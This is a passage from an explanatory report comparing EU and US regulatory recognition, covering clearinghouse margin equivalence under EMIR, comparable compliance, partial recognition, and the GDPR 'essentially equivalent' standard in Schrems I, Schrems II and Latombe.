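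| Minimum liquidation period, swaps | Five days (one day for swaps on farm products, energy and metals) | Five days for OTC derivatives |
| Collection from customers | Gross | Net allowed |
| Minimum confidence level | 99% | 99% for futures, 99.5% for OTC derivatives |
| Limits on sudden margin increases | No specific rule | One of three measures |
| Resources against default | Enough for the largest member's failure, or the two largest at some clearinghouses | Enough for the two largest members' failure |

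ESMA's 2013 advice had listed more gaps. Even for clearinghouses under the CFTC's strictest standards, it named eight areas in which their internal rules should meet EU standards, according to Shearman & Sterling's *Update on Third-Country Equivalence Under EMIR* (2015).

### Why a longer liquidation period can produce less margin

If daily price changes are independent and equally variable, the typical price change over a period grows with the square root of the number of days. A futures contract with a one-day margin of 1 would therefore have a two-day margin of √2, or about 1.41.

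Now suppose a clearing member has two customers, A and B. A "long" position gains when the price rises and a "short" one gains when it falls. The clearinghouse would hold these amounts:

| Customer A | Customer B | One-day gross margin | Two-day net margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 long | 100 short | 200 | 0 |
| 100 long | 50 short | 150 | 71 |
| 100 long | 17 short | 117 | 117 |
| 100 long | 100 long | 200 | 283 |

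The American method produces more margin when the customers' positions differ enough, and the European method produces more when they all bet the same way. If X is the customers' total position on the larger side of the market and Y their total on the smaller side, the two amounts are:

One-day gross = X + Y

Two-day net = 1.41 × (X − Y)

The American amount is higher whenever Y is more than about 17% of X. An authority that compared only the liquidation periods would therefore have rejected the American rule even for portfolios where it left the clearinghouse with more collateral. Comparing only the methods of collection would have led it to reject the European rule for portfolios where that rule provided more. Three financial trade associations later used the margin period as an example when they warned ESMA against a strict line-by-line approach (FIA, ISDA and AFME, 2019).

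ESMA's August 2015 discussion paper, *Review of Article 26 of RTS No 153/2013*, described a preliminary comparison of real portfolios at one EU and one US clearinghouse. One-day gross margin was typically, but not always, higher than two-day net margin. The sample is very small, but the result fits the arithmetic, since a large customer account will usually contain offsetting positions, which reduce net margin but not gross margin.

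The amount held at the clearinghouse is also only one measure of safety. ESMA noted that European clearing members tend to collect two-day margin from each customer separately, even when they pass on only the net amount. In the example with two long customers, a European member would collect 283 and pass on all of it. If the customers held opposite positions, the member would still collect 283 but could keep it all. An American member that charged only the minimum would collect 200 and pass it on in both cases.

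Whether the extra European margin helps depends on who fails. If a customer fails, the clearing member has more collateral to absorb the loss, so it is less likely to fail too. If the clearing member itself fails, the clearinghouse may not be able to use the margin that the member kept. Moving the customers to another firm will also be harder. If two customers' positions cancel out, the clearinghouse may hold no margin for either, and a firm that took on only one of the customers would receive a position with no collateral behind it.

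### Three years of negotiation

On 11 July 2013, the CFTC and the European Commission announced a "Path Forward" on derivatives. They agreed in broad terms to rely on each other's comparable rules instead of applying both sets to the same trade. The same day, CFTC staff called several EU trading rules "essentially identical" to their own. In its advice that September, Hamilton reports, ESMA complained that the US authorities made foreign clearinghouses submit to direct US jurisdiction and follow two sets of rules.

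The delay could have become expensive for European banks under the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation. Banks apply a 2% risk weight to their trade exposures at a "qualifying" clearinghouse. A foreign clearinghouse without recognition would not qualify, so banks would have to treat it like an ordinary company, usually with a risk weight between 20% and 100%. At the Basel minimum capital ratio of 8%, a €1 billion exposure requires €1.6 million of capital at the 2% risk weight and €16 million to €80 million at the higher weights. Gibson Dunn (2016) thought EU firms would probably have stopped clearing in the United States to avoid the higher capital requirement.

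The higher charges were due to start on 15 June 2014. The Commission postponed them twice by six months, and by the end of 2015 it had made four extensions, the last to June 2016. Meanwhile, the Commission approved Australia, Hong Kong, Japan and Singapore in October 2014, and ESMA recognised ten of their clearinghouses in April 2015. Canada, Mexico, South Africa, South Korea and Switzerland followed in November 2015. In May 2015 Jonathan Hill, the EU's financial services commissioner, and Timothy Massad, the CFTC's chairman, issued a joint statement indicating that the American decision needed more work.

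By then the Commission was considering changing the EU's own rule. At its request, ESMA asked the industry in August whether European clearinghouses should be able to use a one-day period for futures if they collected margin gross. ESMA received 25 replies. Respondents agreed that one-day gross collection gives the clearinghouse more margin, at least where customers' positions offset each other, but some pointed out that the European system as a whole holds more margin.

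ESMA proposed the change in December, in a consultation paper also titled *Review of Article 26 of RTS No 153/2013* (2015). ESMA was mainly concerned about competition. If the Commission accepted the American rule but left the European one unchanged, customers of EU clearinghouses would have to post 41% more margin than customers of American ones, and some might move their business. ESMA wanted to offer the one-day method as an option alongside the existing method.

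Hill and Massad announced a settlement on 10 February 2016, after what Hill described as more than three years of discussion. By then there was a new deadline of 21 June, when the EU would start requiring firms to clear certain interest-rate derivatives. Firms could use an American clearinghouse for this only if ESMA had recognised it. The Commission adopted its equivalence decision on 15 March, and the CFTC adopted its own determination on EU clearinghouses the next day.

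### What the Commission required

The Commission's decision applies only to clearinghouses that follow the CFTC's enhanced standards, either because US authorities consider them systemically important or because they have opted in. To qualify for recognition, a clearinghouse must have internal rules that contain three further protections:

1. **Two-day margin on members' own futures positions.** A clearing member's own account has a single owner, so gross and net collection give the same result. A one-day period therefore produces less margin, 100 instead of 141 for a position of 100 contracts.
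2. **Limits on procyclicality.** A margin model that relies on recent prices may ask for little in calm markets and much more in a crisis, when members are short of cash. The clearinghouse must use a measure equivalent to one of the EU's three options. It can add a buffer of at least 25% and let members use it up as margin requirements rise, give stressed periods at least 25% of the weight in its data, or set a floor based on ten years of price changes.
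3. **"Cover 2" default resources.** The clearinghouse must hold enough money in advance to survive the failure of the two members to which it has the largest exposures, in extreme but plausible market conditions. Among clearinghouses under its enhanced standards, the CFTC required this only of those that were systemically important in several jurisdictions or had a more complex mix of risks.

These conditions have an advantage over those the SEC imposed on European dealers, because the home regulator has a reason to enforce them. Once the CFTC approves a clearinghouse's internal rules, they legally bind the clearinghouse, and the CFTC can punish a breach. ESMA checks that the protections are in place before it recognises the clearinghouse, and can withdraw recognition if they lapse.

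The Commission imposed no condition on the liquidation period for customers' futures because it reasoned that gross collection "compensates for the difference in the liquidation period". EU clearinghouses must hold enough liquid resources to cover the failure of two members, but the Commission also accepted American ones that covered only the largest member if they had arrangements to meet any remaining shortfall. In both cases it concluded that the outcomes were equivalent despite the different rules.

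In its decision, the Commission did not mention that the US confidence level for swaps was 99%, lower than the EU's 99.5%. If price changes follow a normal distribution, margin at 99.5% is about 11% higher than at 99%. Gross collection might make up the difference for customers' positions, but it cannot for members' own. The Commission may have thought the gap too small to matter, but it insisted on the EU standard for members' futures and didn't explain why it treated swaps differently.

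### The exemption for farm contracts

The margin conditions do not apply to certain American agricultural contracts, such as those on grain, sugar, cocoa or lumber. To be exempt, a contract generally must not name a place of production or delivery in the EU. A clearinghouse that handles only exempt contracts also need not meet the cover-2 condition.

The Commission justified this exemption by arguing that a failure would do little harm in Europe, because most users of the contracts are American non-financial businesses managing commercial risks. Its reasoning on Singapore was similar. But the CFTC and European Commission's *Common approach for transatlantic CCPs* (2016) gives another reason, the importance of the contracts to "US farmers and ranchers", which has no bearing on whether European firms are safe.

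A contract loses its exemption if EU firms account for most of the clearinghouse's business in it and an EU clearinghouse also offers it. The first test makes sense as a measure of European exposure. The second is harder to justify on grounds of risk, because European firms face the same risk whether or not an EU clearinghouse offers the contract. But it does protect EU clearinghouses from competitors with lower margin requirements.

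### What the CFTC gave in return

EU clearinghouses that register with the CFTC could now follow EU rules on financial resources, risk management, settlement and default procedures instead of the corresponding American rules. A&O Shearman's *Update On Third Country Equivalence Under EMIR* (2015, later revised to cover the settlement) adds that CFTC staff stopped applying certain requirements to some clearing members of these clearinghouses and their customers. The staff also promised to propose a simpler registration process.

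The arrangement was unequal in form. A recognised American clearinghouse could serve EU firms under American rules and supervision, plus the protections it had added to its internal rules. A European clearinghouse still had to register in the United States and answer to the CFTC, and could use substituted compliance for only part of the American rulebook.

The Commission relied on the CFTC's power to grant substituted compliance when it found that the agency met EMIR's condition on recognising foreign clearinghouses. The CFTC did not adopt its substituted compliance determination for EU clearinghouses until the following day. De Houwer and De Smet describe the American policy as a direct result of the negotiations. The Commission had therefore helped to create the evidence for its finding.

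### Why agreement took so long

The European method explains part of the delay. ESMA's advice identified where American requirements differed from EU ones, but the Commission had to judge whether European firms would face more risk. For customer margin, that required comparing the amounts clearinghouses would hold. ESMA described such a comparison, which covered only two clearinghouses, almost two years after its advice. The final decision included no figures. The argument about gross collection was sound for many portfolios, but the Commission could have made it in 2013, when both rules were already known.

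The number of gaps in the American rules does not explain the delay. South Korea received its decision four months before the United States, even though ESMA had listed 21 areas in which at least some South Korean clearinghouses would need to adopt EU standards, compared with eight for American clearinghouses under the enhanced regime. The Commission's policy of scrutinising larger markets more closely could explain the delay, but clearinghouses in larger markets are also more likely to take business from European ones.

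On the American side, the CFTC's insistence on registering foreign clearinghouses was a bigger problem than the comparison of rules. Registration made those clearinghouses follow two sets of rules, so the European Commission could plausibly say that the United States did not meet EMIR's condition on recognition. It therefore had a reason to withhold a decision until the CFTC offered a concession. The CFTC could withhold substituted compliance until US clearinghouses had access to the EU.

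The two sides settled the dispute by bargaining, each granting access in return for access. Bargaining probably explains the timing of the two decisions and at least part of the farm exemption, but it didn't entirely displace the prudential assessment, since all three conditions addressed real differences in protection. The repeated extensions spared banks the higher capital charges but may also have let the talks drag on. The start of mandatory clearing in June 2016 put more pressure on both sides, because American clearinghouses could lose European business and European firms could have fewer clearinghouses to choose from.

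The dispute also changed European policy. On 5 April 2016, the day the equivalence decision took effect, ESMA published its final proposal to let EU clearinghouses use one-day gross margin for customers' futures. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA final report on review of EMIR standards* (2016), responses to ESMA's consultation had confirmed that the method gave sufficient protection. ESMA had regarded two days as a prudent minimum because of the time needed to sell or transfer positions. It acknowledged in its discussion paper that the new approach was based instead on whether the clearinghouse would have enough resources.

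ESMA did not fully apply this reasoning to swaps. Both sides required a five-day period for most swaps, but American clearinghouses had to collect customers' margin gross, so the EU's minimum was weaker for accounts with offsetting positions. ESMA had raised the possibility of a seven-day period for net accounts, then dropped it. It expected no regulatory arbitrage from the difference and feared that higher margin would make clearing members less willing to serve customers just as clearing became mandatory.

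## Recognising part of a foreign regime

An authority can limit recognition to certain firms, activities or rules. The European Commission's 2016 decision on American clearinghouses left out some clearinghouses and exempted certain farm contracts from its margin conditions. In 2013, the CFTC accepted EU rules on trade confirmation but not on clearing. Partial recognition spares firms some duplication without requiring the authority to accept rules it distrusts. It is difficult, however, because rules on one subject often depend on rules on another.

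### Comparable compliance under EMIR

Under Article 25a of EMIR, a foreign clearinghouse that ESMA considers systemically important can ask ESMA to treat compliance with its home rules as compliance with some or all of EMIR's requirements. EU law calls this comparable compliance. ESMA (2025) confirmed in December 2025 that LCH Ltd in London is in this class of clearinghouses.

ESMA assesses each clearinghouse individually rather than its country as a whole. ESMA's *Technical Advice on Comparable Compliance under article 25a of EMIR* (2019) explains that two clearinghouses in the same country may get different results because they clear different products.

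The clearinghouse must name the requirements it wants to meet through home rules and explain why those rules satisfy them. ESMA then has 90 working days from receiving a complete request to decide. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/1304* (2020) sets out what ESMA checks, including the following:

| Subject | Examples of what ESMA checks |
|---|---|
| Capital | At least €7.5 million of permanent capital, and enough to cover four types of risk |
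| Organisation | Independent board members, separate reporting lines for risk managers, records kept for at least ten years |
| Conduct | Fair admission criteria, published fees, separate accounts for members' and customers' assets |
| Financial safety | Margin that covers at least 99% of changes in exposure, a default fund that can withstand the failure of the two largest members, no member's group providing more than 25% of the credit lines needed |
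| Links with other clearinghouses | Controls on the risks of the link, examined in detail if the other clearinghouse is in the EU |

For organisation, conduct and financial safety, ESMA must grant comparable compliance if the clearinghouse meets every relevant item on the list and any conditions in the Commission's equivalence decision for its country. Before refusing, ESMA must check its understanding with the home regulator and inform the Commission, because a refusal may cast doubt on that equivalence decision.

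### How the list leaves room for judgement

The list follows EMIR article by article, as a rule-by-rule test would, but many of its items describe a general standard that different rules could meet. For instance, EMIR's technical standards require a clearinghouse to plan to restore critical functions within two hours of a disruption, while the list requires only "timely recovery".

It is unclear how far ESMA should look beyond the list to those technical standards. The standards set a 99.5% confidence level for margin on OTC derivatives, while the list sets a minimum of 99%. After publishing its draft in June 2020, the Commission added a sentence to a recital stating that ESMA should also consider the technical standards, including those on margin. Recitals guide interpretation but do not themselves impose duties. A clearinghouse that collected margin on swaps at 99% would therefore meet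 the figure on the list but could not be sure of approval.

The capital test combines several requirements into one total. Suppose a clearinghouse's home law requires €40 million for winding down the business, €30 million for operational and legal risks, and €20 million for credit and market risks that margin and the default fund do not cover. That law has no charge for business risk, so ESMA uses the EU formula, which gives €15 million. The clearinghouse needs €105 million in total, no matter how its home law divides the amount. But because ESMA uses the home formula wherever there is one, the total would fall to €80 million if home law required only €5 million for operational and legal risks, even if the risks were the same.

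The regulation provides for a direct comparison of objectives when EMIR and home law conflict. The clearinghouse must show that it cannot meet the EMIR requirement without breaking a mandatory home rule, that the home framework "effectively achieves the same objectives", and that it complies with that framework. It cannot use this outcome test merely because a home rule differs from the EMIR requirement.

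### What respondents to ESMA's consultation wanted

ESMA had proposed a stricter system. In its 2019 advice, it described its approach as requirement by requirement but "on an outcome basis", with four steps:

1. match each EMIR requirement with the corresponding home rules;
2. accept home rules that are equal to the EMIR requirement or at least as strict;
3. ask whether the remaining home rules still achieve the EMIR requirement's objective;
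4. decide which EMIR requirements the clearinghouse can meet through home rules.

For a list of "core provisions", a clearinghouse's home rules had to be at least as strict as EMIR at all times. If they were as strict only on average, the clearinghouse generally had to adopt the EMIR requirement as a minimum in its internal rules. ESMA did not offer this option for margin, liquidity, collateral and settlement, after European central banks objected to it.

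ESMA received 15 responses. Most respondents from the EU supported the proposal, but some in the UK, which was then preparing to leave, sided with the non-EU respondents who objected. Some argued that "comparable" means similar, not the same or stricter. Others pointed out that a regime based on broad principles may have no detailed rule to match a detailed EU one. Several thought the exercise repeated the Commission's equivalence assessment and wanted ESMA to compare the two regimes as a whole. These respondents included foreign clearinghouses, which stood to save money if ESMA relied on their home rules.

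ESMA answered that every applicant already needs an equivalence decision, so if it relied on that decision alone, every applicant would pass. This is a good argument. ESMA also said that a holistic assessment could only grant or refuse comparable compliance in full. This is less convincing, because ESMA could have grouped requirements by regulatory objective, as some respondents had suggested, and accepted some groups but not others.

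The European Commission tried to meet some of these objections in its June 2020 draft, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/* (2020). According to the explanatory memorandum, it dropped both the separate treatment of core provisions and the use of EMIR as a minimum, and the new list no longer reflected a strict requirement-by-requirement approach. Some respondents had also wanted a clearinghouse to be able to make up for a shortfall on one requirement by doing better on another. The Commission allowed this only within the capital total, since the clearinghouse must still meet every relevant item.

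The final regulation was unclear on whether ESMA could approve some items on the list and reject others. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2987* (2024) settled this by allowing ESMA to grant comparable compliance "in part or in full" and to withdraw it for a single requirement. It also explicitly confirmed, as ESMA (2021) had asked legislators to do, that ESMA keeps its supervisory powers over a clearinghouse that relies on home rules.

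### Canada's data adequacy decision

The Commission's December 2001 adequacy decision for Canada covers only recipients that are subject to the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA) when they handle the transferred data. An EU company can send personal data to these recipients without extra safeguards. PIPEDA mainly covers private organisations engaged in commercial activities. To send data to other recipients, such as a federal government department, the company needs another legal basis, often a contract with standard data protection terms. The Commission reviewed the decision in January 2024 and kept it in force.

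This design lets the Commission accept one Canadian law without judging every privacy law in the country. A sender can also usually tell whether an online shop or a software company is covered. It is harder to tell with employee records, because PIPEDA covers them at federally regulated businesses such as banks and airlines, but not at most other private employers. The decision applies if a German company sends staff files to a Canadian bank, but not if it sends them to a Canadian supermarket chain, although the decision would cover the chain's customer data.

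Someone whose data go to a Toronto software company relies partly on Canadian laws other than PIPEDA, the law that the Commission recognised. PIPEDA allows the company to give personal data to the police without the person's consent in some circumstances, but what the police may then do with the data depends mostly on other laws.

### The 2017 decisions on uncleared margin

When two firms trade a swap without a clearinghouse, they usually have to exchange margin directly. On 13 October 2017 the EU and the CFTC recognised each other's rules on this margin, as Giancarlo announced in *Prepared Remarks of Chairman J. Christopher Giancarlo at Press Conference* (2017). The decisions covered only that subject, but the CFTC's determination extended to all aspects of its margin rule, according to Skadden's *CFTC and European Commission Make Progress on Cross-Border Agreements* (2017). The agency considered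 objectives and outcomes without demanding "strict uniformity".

Margin was relatively easy to separate because both sides started from the same international standard, written by the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision and IOSCO. It calls for enough initial margin to cover losses over ten days with 99% confidence. Gibson Dunn (2017) reports that the CFTC's analysis mainly stressed the EU's alignment with this standard. This alignment is good evidence that the two sets of rules required similar amounts of margin, but weaker evidence that firms collected those amounts.

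The CFTC's decision applied only to dealers without a US banking regulator, as Latham & Watkins' *CFTC Publishes Long-Awaited Comparability Determination for EU Margin Rules* (2017) explains. It therefore gave no relief to Deutsche Bank, whose American margin rules come from the Federal Reserve.

The relief also depended on who was trading and whether the dealer was giving or collecting margin. Suppose an American dealer covered by the CFTC's rule trades with a French bank that has no American guarantee and is not a dealer registered with the CFTC. Under CFTC Regulation 23.160, the American dealer can follow EU rules for the initial margin it gives the bank, but must follow American rules for the initial margin it collects. This division makes sense because margin protects the party that collects it.

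### When rules depend on one another

A clearinghouse's margin and default fund both absorb losses when a member fails, so a high requirement for one can make up for a low requirement for the other. Suppose Northland requires clearinghouses to hold margin of 100 and a default fund of 20, while Southland requires margin of 80 and a default fund of 50. Southland's clearinghouses hold more in total, 130 against 120. But if Northland assesses margin separately, it will reject Southland's margin rule.

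Now suppose a Southland clearinghouse serves customers in Northland, and each country's rules apply to its whole business. Its total resources depend on what each country recognises:

| Recognition | Margin | Default fund | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, so it must meet the higher requirement on each subject | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| Northland accepts Southland's margin rule | 80 | 50 | 130 |
| Southland also accepts Northland's default fund rule | 80 | 20 | 100 |

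If only Northland grants recognition, the clearinghouse must still follow all of Southland's rules, so it cannot hold less than Southland's total. If Southland also accepts Northland's rule on one subject, the clearinghouse can combine the two lighter requirements and hold less than either country intended, even though each country may have good reason to accept the other's rule.

A similar gap can arise from a single recognition decision if some of the foreign rules do not apply to the business in question. The SEC guarded against this with its conditions on the scope of foreign rules. It also guarded against selective use by linking record-keeping to capital and margin.

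Some rules adjust automatically when another safeguard is weaker. EMIR requires a default fund to cover losses that margin would not cover in extreme but plausible conditions. If Northland's rule worked this way and the extreme loss were 120, a clearinghouse with margin of 80 would need a default fund of 40, not 20, bringing its total to 120. However, the failed member provides its own margin, while the other members provide much of the default fund, so the other members would bear more of the loss even though the total was the same.

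A weakness in one foreign rule can have a larger effect when other rules depend on it. The CFTC's 8% capital minimum, for example, depends on the margin for a dealer's uncleared swaps. If a dealer could calculate this minimum from a foreign rule that required less margin, its capital requirement would fall along with its margin.

### Tests for a safe boundary

Before recognising one category, an authority should list all the rules that firms would still have to follow, including any exceptions that the other country has granted. It can then estimate the result of each combination that firms could choose and compare it with the result of its own rules. This quickly becomes impractical, because a choice between two sets of rules in each of ten categories produces 1,024 combinations. The authority can reduce that number by requiring firms to take related categories together. In particular, if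 it accepts a weak margin rule because the foreign default fund is large, it should also require firms that use the margin rule to follow the foreign default fund rule.

The authority should also check whether losses in the unrecognised part could spread to the recognised part. ESMA raised this problem in its 2019 advice, when respondents wanted it to consider how much of a clearinghouse's business is in EU currencies. It replied that EMIR's requirements cannot apply product by product, because several products may share a risk model or default resources. If one default fund covers both interest-rate swaps and credit default swaps, European members that clear only interest-rate swaps can still lose money when another member fails because of its credit default swaps.

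EU law allows the Commission, on ESMA's recommendation, to stop a foreign clearinghouse from offering a particular service under its recognition, even if the clearinghouse fully complies with EMIR. In 2021 ESMA considered this for three services at two London clearinghouses, LCH Ltd and ICE Clear Europe, but decided not to recommend it. Withdrawing recognition from a service can reduce European firms' exposure to it if it has its own default fund, but if it shares a fund with other services, firms that stay in those services remain exposed.

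Finally, firms need to know which side of the boundary they are on before they act, and should not be able to cross it just by relabelling their business. The CFTC's distinction between collecting and giving margin is easy to apply because the direction of payment is obvious. The boundary for Canada is harder to apply to employee records because a sender in Germany has to know how Canadian law divides responsibility for employers between the federal government and the provinces.

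## The "essentially equivalent" standard for personal data

The European Commission also decides whether other countries protect personal data well enough, but it has much less discretion here than in finance. Anyone whose data may leave the EU can start a challenge that ends at the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court. The CJEU struck down the Commission's adequacy decisions on the United States in 2015 and 2020, and an appeal over their replacement is now before it.

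### What Article 45 tells the Commission to consider

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law since 2018, restricts transfers of personal data to other countries. Under Article 45, the Commission can allow data to flow freely to a country, or to a territory or sector within it, that ensures "an adequate level of protection". It must consider:

- the rule of law, human rights, and the relevant legislation and its implementation, including laws on national security and official access to data;
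- individuals' enforceable rights and their means of redress;
- whether independent supervisory authorities exist and work effectively;
- the country's international commitments.

Without an adequacy decision, companies often rely on standard contractual clauses, which oblige the recipient to protect the data. But these clauses do not bind the recipient's government, which is why much of the litigation has been about government surveillance.

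### Schrems I and the meaning of "adequate"

In 2000 the Commission approved Safe Harbour, a scheme in which American companies certified that they followed a set of privacy principles. By September 2013 it had 3,246 members. In June 2013, after Edward Snowden's revelations about the US National Security Agency, an Austrian Facebook user named Max Schrems asked the Irish data protection authority to stop Facebook from sending his data to the United States. The authority refused, partly because the Commission had already found American protection adequate. Schrems challenged the refusal in the Irish High Court, which referred the case to the CJEU.

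The CJEU's *Schrems* (2015) judgment, usually called Schrems I, interpreted the 1995 directive that preceded the GDPR, which did not define "adequate" protection. The Court held that a foreign country's protection must be "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, though not identical. The country may use different means, provided they "prove, in practice, effective". The Commission must therefore examine how a country applies its rules as well as what they require.

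The Court invalidated the decision because the Commission had not found that American law limited surveillance or gave Europeans a remedy against it. Safe Harbour's privacy principles could not provide these protections, since they bound companies but not American authorities, and companies had to disregard them whenever US law conflicted with them. The ground was fairly narrow, and the Court did not need to examine the content of the principles.

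It also identified two defects that compromise the "essence" of a right, the part that no public interest can override. A law that gives authorities generalised access to the content of communications compromises the essence of the right to privacy. A law that gives people no legal means to see, correct or erase data about themselves compromises the essence of the right to judicial protection.

### Schrems II on proportionality and redress

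The Commission replaced Safe Harbour with Privacy Shield in 2016, and this time it analysed American surveillance law at length. In the CJEU's *Data Protection Commissioner v Facebook Ireland Ltd and Maximillian Schrems* (2020), known as Schrems II, the Court found that the law fell short. FRA's *CJEU Case C-311/13 / Judgment*, a digest by the EU's human rights agency, reproduces most of the reasoning. The argument on proportionality runs as follows:

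1. An authority that obtains someone's personal data interferes with the rights to privacy and data protection, even if the data are not sensitive and the person suffers no harm.
2. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights permits this only if a law provides for it and the interference is necessary and proportionate.
3. To be proportionate, the law that grants the power must itself define the power's limits, with clear rules and minimum safeguards.
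4. Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act set no limits on the power to run foreign intelligence programmes and gave no guarantees to non-Americans who might be targets.
5. A presidential directive did restrain the agencies, but the US government conceded that individuals could not enforce it in court.
6. American limits on surveillance were therefore not essentially equivalent to those the Charter requires.

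The third premise is the most open to dispute. An American official could accept that surveillance must have limits and still ask why the law granting the power must set them, if internal rules restrain the agencies just as well. The Court's answer depends on who can change and enforce the limits. A government can rewrite its internal rules more easily than a statute, and people outside the government may be unable to enforce those rules.

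The argument on redress is separate:

1. The Charter entitles people whose EU rights are violated to an effective remedy before an independent and impartial tribunal.
2. They must therefore be able to bring a case before such a body to see, correct or erase their data.
3. The Commission itself had found no such route for surveillance under Executive Order 12333, a presidential order on intelligence gathering.
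4. It relied instead on a new ombudsperson, whose role the US Secretary of State had described in a letter.
5. The arrangement did not guarantee the ombudsperson's independence or provide any power to bind the intelligence agencies.
6. Europeans therefore lacked a remedy essentially equivalent to the one the Charter requires.

Either the unlimited surveillance powers or the lack of a tribunal to hear complaints would have been enough on its own to defeat the decision.

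### Latombe and the pending appeal

In October 2022 the United States responded with Executive Order 14086, which limits intelligence gathering to what is necessary and proportionate. It also created a two-stage complaints system. A civil liberties officer within the intelligence services investigates first, and a new Data Protection Review Court can then review the officer's decision and issue rulings that bind the agencies. In July 2023 the Commission adopted a third adequacy decision on this basis, for the EU–US Data Privacy Framework.

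Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court, which sits below the CJEU, to annul the adequacy decision for the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. The court dismissed his case on 3 September 2025. The following answers come from eucrim's *General Court Confirms Adequacy of U.S. Data Protection*, SCL's *EU General Court rejects legal challenge to EU-US data transfer framework* and the notice of appeal in *Case C-703/25 P*, published in the Official Journal of the European Union (2025).

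| Latombe's objection | The General Court's answer |
|---|---|
| The review court depends on the executive | It is separate from the officer whose decisions it reviews, and its judges can lose their posts only for valid reasons |
| A regulation by the Attorney General created it, not a statute | The safeguards for independence matter, not the formal status of the text |
| No independent body approves bulk collection (gathering data without individual targets) in advance | Schrems II requires only judicial review afterwards |
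| The President can secretly add to the permitted purposes of bulk collection | This does not breach the requirements of European human rights case law |
| US law has no general protection against fully automated decisions | Rules for particular sectors, such as home loans and employment, give essentially equivalent protection |

The General Court was more willing than the CJEU to accept unfamiliar legal forms. Its conclusion about the review court is reasonable if the safeguards work, but those safeguards rest on executive measures that a later administration could withdraw without Congress's approval. The General Court's reasoning on redress also has a gap. Under the order, a complainant gets the same standard reply whether the review court found no violation or found one and ordered a remedy. That reply does not seem to give people access to their data, which Schrems II treated as part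 of the remedy.

The date of the assessment is also disputed. The General Court assessed the situation as it stood when the Commission adopted the decision in 2023, so it did not consider later changes at the US privacy oversight board, which the Attorney General consults when appointing the review court's judges. A commentary in EU Law Analysis (2025) describes this as a departure from earlier case law, and Schrems I did require courts to take account of later circumstances. The difference may be procedural. Latombe brought an annulment action, in which EU courts normally judge a measure as of its adoption, whereas Schrems I reached the CJEU as a question from a national court.

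Latombe appealed to the CJEU on 31 October 2025. His four grounds repeat the first four objections in the table. The appeal was still undecided on 19 November 2026, the date of the latest report on it (Duball, 2026, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*). More than 3,700 organisations were then using the framework.

### Core elements in the adequacy referential

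The judgments say little about the ordinary rules that companies must follow. For those, the Commission has guidance from the EU's national data protection authorities, the Article 29 Working Party's *Adequacy Referential* (2018), which their successor body, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), endorsed. The authorities wrote that the aim is not to "mirror point by point the European legislation" but to establish its core requirements. They then listed elements that a foreign system "must contain". The main ones leave some freedom over the means:

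| Core element | What the country must have | What it may do differently |
|---|---|---|
| Basic concepts | Ideas consistent with EU law, such as "personal data" | Use other terms |
| Limits on use | Lawful grounds, specific purposes, accurate data, and retention no longer than necessary | Choose its own lawful grounds, if it states them clearly |
| Individual rights | Information, access, correction, erasure and objection | Make exceptions, for instance for criminal investigations |
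| Onward transfers | Adequate protection when the recipient passes data on | Use contracts to secure it |
| Supervision | A completely independent authority that can open its own investigations | Have one authority or several |
| Accountability | Organisations able to demonstrate compliance | Rely on records, impact assessments or data protection officers |
| Redress | Independent adjudication, with compensation and sanctions where appropriate | Use courts or arbitration |

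The authorities set four guarantees for government access to data: clear and accessible rules, proof of necessity and proportionality, independent oversight, and effective remedies. All four apply to every country, though they may apply differently to police work and national security.

Strength in one element does not make up for the absence of another. Suppose a country fines companies heavily for misusing data and has a large, independent regulator, but gives neither citizens nor foreigners a remedy against its intelligence services. That country fails the standard even if it polices companies better than the EU does. The SEC took a similar approach to European capital rules when it refused to let stress tests replace a liquidity requirement.

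### An outcome test or a checklist

The first reason to call this an outcome test is the wording of Schrems I, which requires protection to exist "in fact" and lets the country choose its own means if they work. *Latombe* shows that this freedom exists in practice. The referential calls for legal safeguards on automated decisions, yet the General Court accepted a collection of American rules for particular sectors. It also dismissed differences in wording between the framework's security rules and the GDPR's, which Shoosmiths' *US data transfers no more groundhog day* summarises as "mere quibbling". In the notation used earlier, the foreign regime passes if R(F) ≥ R(D) − t, where "essentially" means that the tolerance t is small.

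That formula leaves out the core elements, though. Suppose officials could score three elements out of 100, with 70 as the minimum for each:

| | Rules for companies | Supervision | Remedies against surveillance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 95 | 95 | 35 | 75 |
| Country B | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 |

An outcome test of the whole regime would treat the two countries alike, but only country B passes under the EU's standard. Applicants understand the difference. When the UK sought an adequacy decision after Brexit, for example, its government's *Adequacy Referential* went through the authorities' list "systematically" to show that British law met each item.

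The standard is best described as an outcome test that the Commission applies to one element at a time. Every element must be present, as on a checklist, but most describe a function, such as independent supervision, that different rules can perform. A much narrower rule-by-rule test would have rejected the American sector rules on automated decisions because no single provision matched the GDPR's.

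A right to go to court is partly an end in itself, whereas financial rules are a means to something else, such as fewer defaults, which a regulator can in principle compare. Someone who cannot challenge an intelligence agency in court lacks that right even if no agency has ever looked at their data. Reading the law therefore tells an assessor more about the outcome for data protection than for clearinghouse margin, and the CJEU could find American protection insufficient without knowing how many Europeans were under surveillance. The text of the law is still not enough to show that a country meets the standard, because the right must also work in practice.

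A dispute in 2026 shows why the classification matters. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the US Supreme Court upheld the President's decision to remove, without cause, a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces companies' promises under the framework. Alex Greenstein, who runs the framework at the US Department of Commerce, made an argument about outcomes, telling a conference that he saw no practical impact because the FTC can still enforce those promises. The campaign group noyb, which Schrems founded, responded with *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026), which argues that the FTC may no longer be independent. If independence is a core element, unchanged enforcement is not enough to show essential equivalence. Duball reports that the EDPB asked the Commission in July to review the framework, and that in November a Commission official described its assessment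 as ongoing.

### When a court has the last word

A person who doubts an adequacy decision can complain to a national data protection authority. The authority must investigate but cannot overrule the Commission. If it finds the complaint well founded, it must be able to take the matter to a national court, and if it rejects the complaint, the person can go to court. A national court that shares the doubts refers the question to the CJEU, which alone can invalidate the decision. Firms have no comparable way to challenge an equivalence decision in finance.

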